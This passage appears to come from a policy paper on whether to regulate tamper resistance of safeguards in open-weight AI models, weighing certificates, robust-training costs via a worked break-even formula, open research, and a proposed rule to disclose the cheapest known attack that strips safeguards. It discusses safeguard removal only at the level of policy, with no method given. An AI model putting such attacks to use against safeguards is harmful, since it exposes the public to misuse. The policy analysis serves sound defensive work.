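Any of the four would need an exemption for models that, even without safeguards, add little to what people can already download. Otherwise developers would spend money protecting knowledge that is freely available elsewhere. The computing threshold is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, since a small model trained on specialised biological data may be more worrying than a much larger general one.

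### Whether to regulate before a good defence exists

People who want to wait fear that an early certificate would reassure people who should stay cautious. Cullen and colleagues make this argument about mathematical certificates for image classifiers, which they say may offer more "security theater" than security. A company that trusts its certificate may see no need for other protections. The certificate can even help attackers by showing them where not to look. A tamper-resistance certificate could have similar effects. A hospital might drop its own filters because the model it downloaded was "certified", and a public report of failed attacks would save a criminal from repeating them.

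Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, object to the cost. They studied companies that use AI for tasks such as detecting fraud, and argue that most don't need models that resist attack. Training such a model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and the result is usually less accurate. In their simplified model, an ordinary system has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. A robust system handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs, but its accuracy is lower by z. If all errors cost the same, the two systems break even, before training costs, when

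z = p × A

With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, z is 0.0095, so the robust system has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having.

The result changes completely if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge they can. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the same assumptions give

z = r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p)

For r = 100, z is about 0.48, and the robust system would be worth having even at 47% accuracy. Help with a biological weapon could be far more than 100 times as harmful as an ordinary wrong answer. The company in this model also bears the losses from both kinds of error, whereas an open-weight developer loses customers if a safeguard makes its AI less useful, but other people suffer most of the harm if somebody removes the safeguard. Developers therefore have a reason to spend too little on safeguards, which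 strengthens the case for regulation.

The loss of open research is a serious objection to requiring a level of tamper resistance that no defence can reach. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the state of the art. Regulators who set such a requirement would lose work of this kind, including some of the research needed to build better defences. Developers in other countries could still publish their models, and people everywhere could download them.

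Those who want rules now point out that nobody can recall released weights. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months, while closed developers were reporting that their models were approaching critical levels of risk. The AES competition took 28 months from submission to selection, and a standard that took as long would arrive after two to four times that lag. Meanwhile, developers could keep citing thousands of steps or a favourable average, and buyers would have no way to compare the claims.

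The two sides are mostly worried about different rules. False confidence and blocked releases are dangers of a set level, and to some extent of any certificate with a reassuring name. Unchecked claims are a reason for disclosure and a named test, neither of which requires a defence that works. A regulator could therefore act now without certifying anything. For example:

*Before publishing the weights of a covered model, the developer must publish the cheapest attack known to remove its safeguards, described by type, total cost and result, and must state who searched for it and for how many hours. A developer who has not searched must say so.*

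Regulators could later require a named test, once somebody maintains a suitable battery, and could require independent evaluation first for the few models that would be most dangerous without their safeguards. They should not require a set level of tamper resistance until at least one safeguard has survived serious attacks at that level. If a regulator decides before then that a model is too dangerous to release without working safeguards, it should openly prohibit publication of the weights. Requiring a level that nobody can reach would also block publication, but it would encourage developers and laboratories to find ways to pass without making the model truly resistant.
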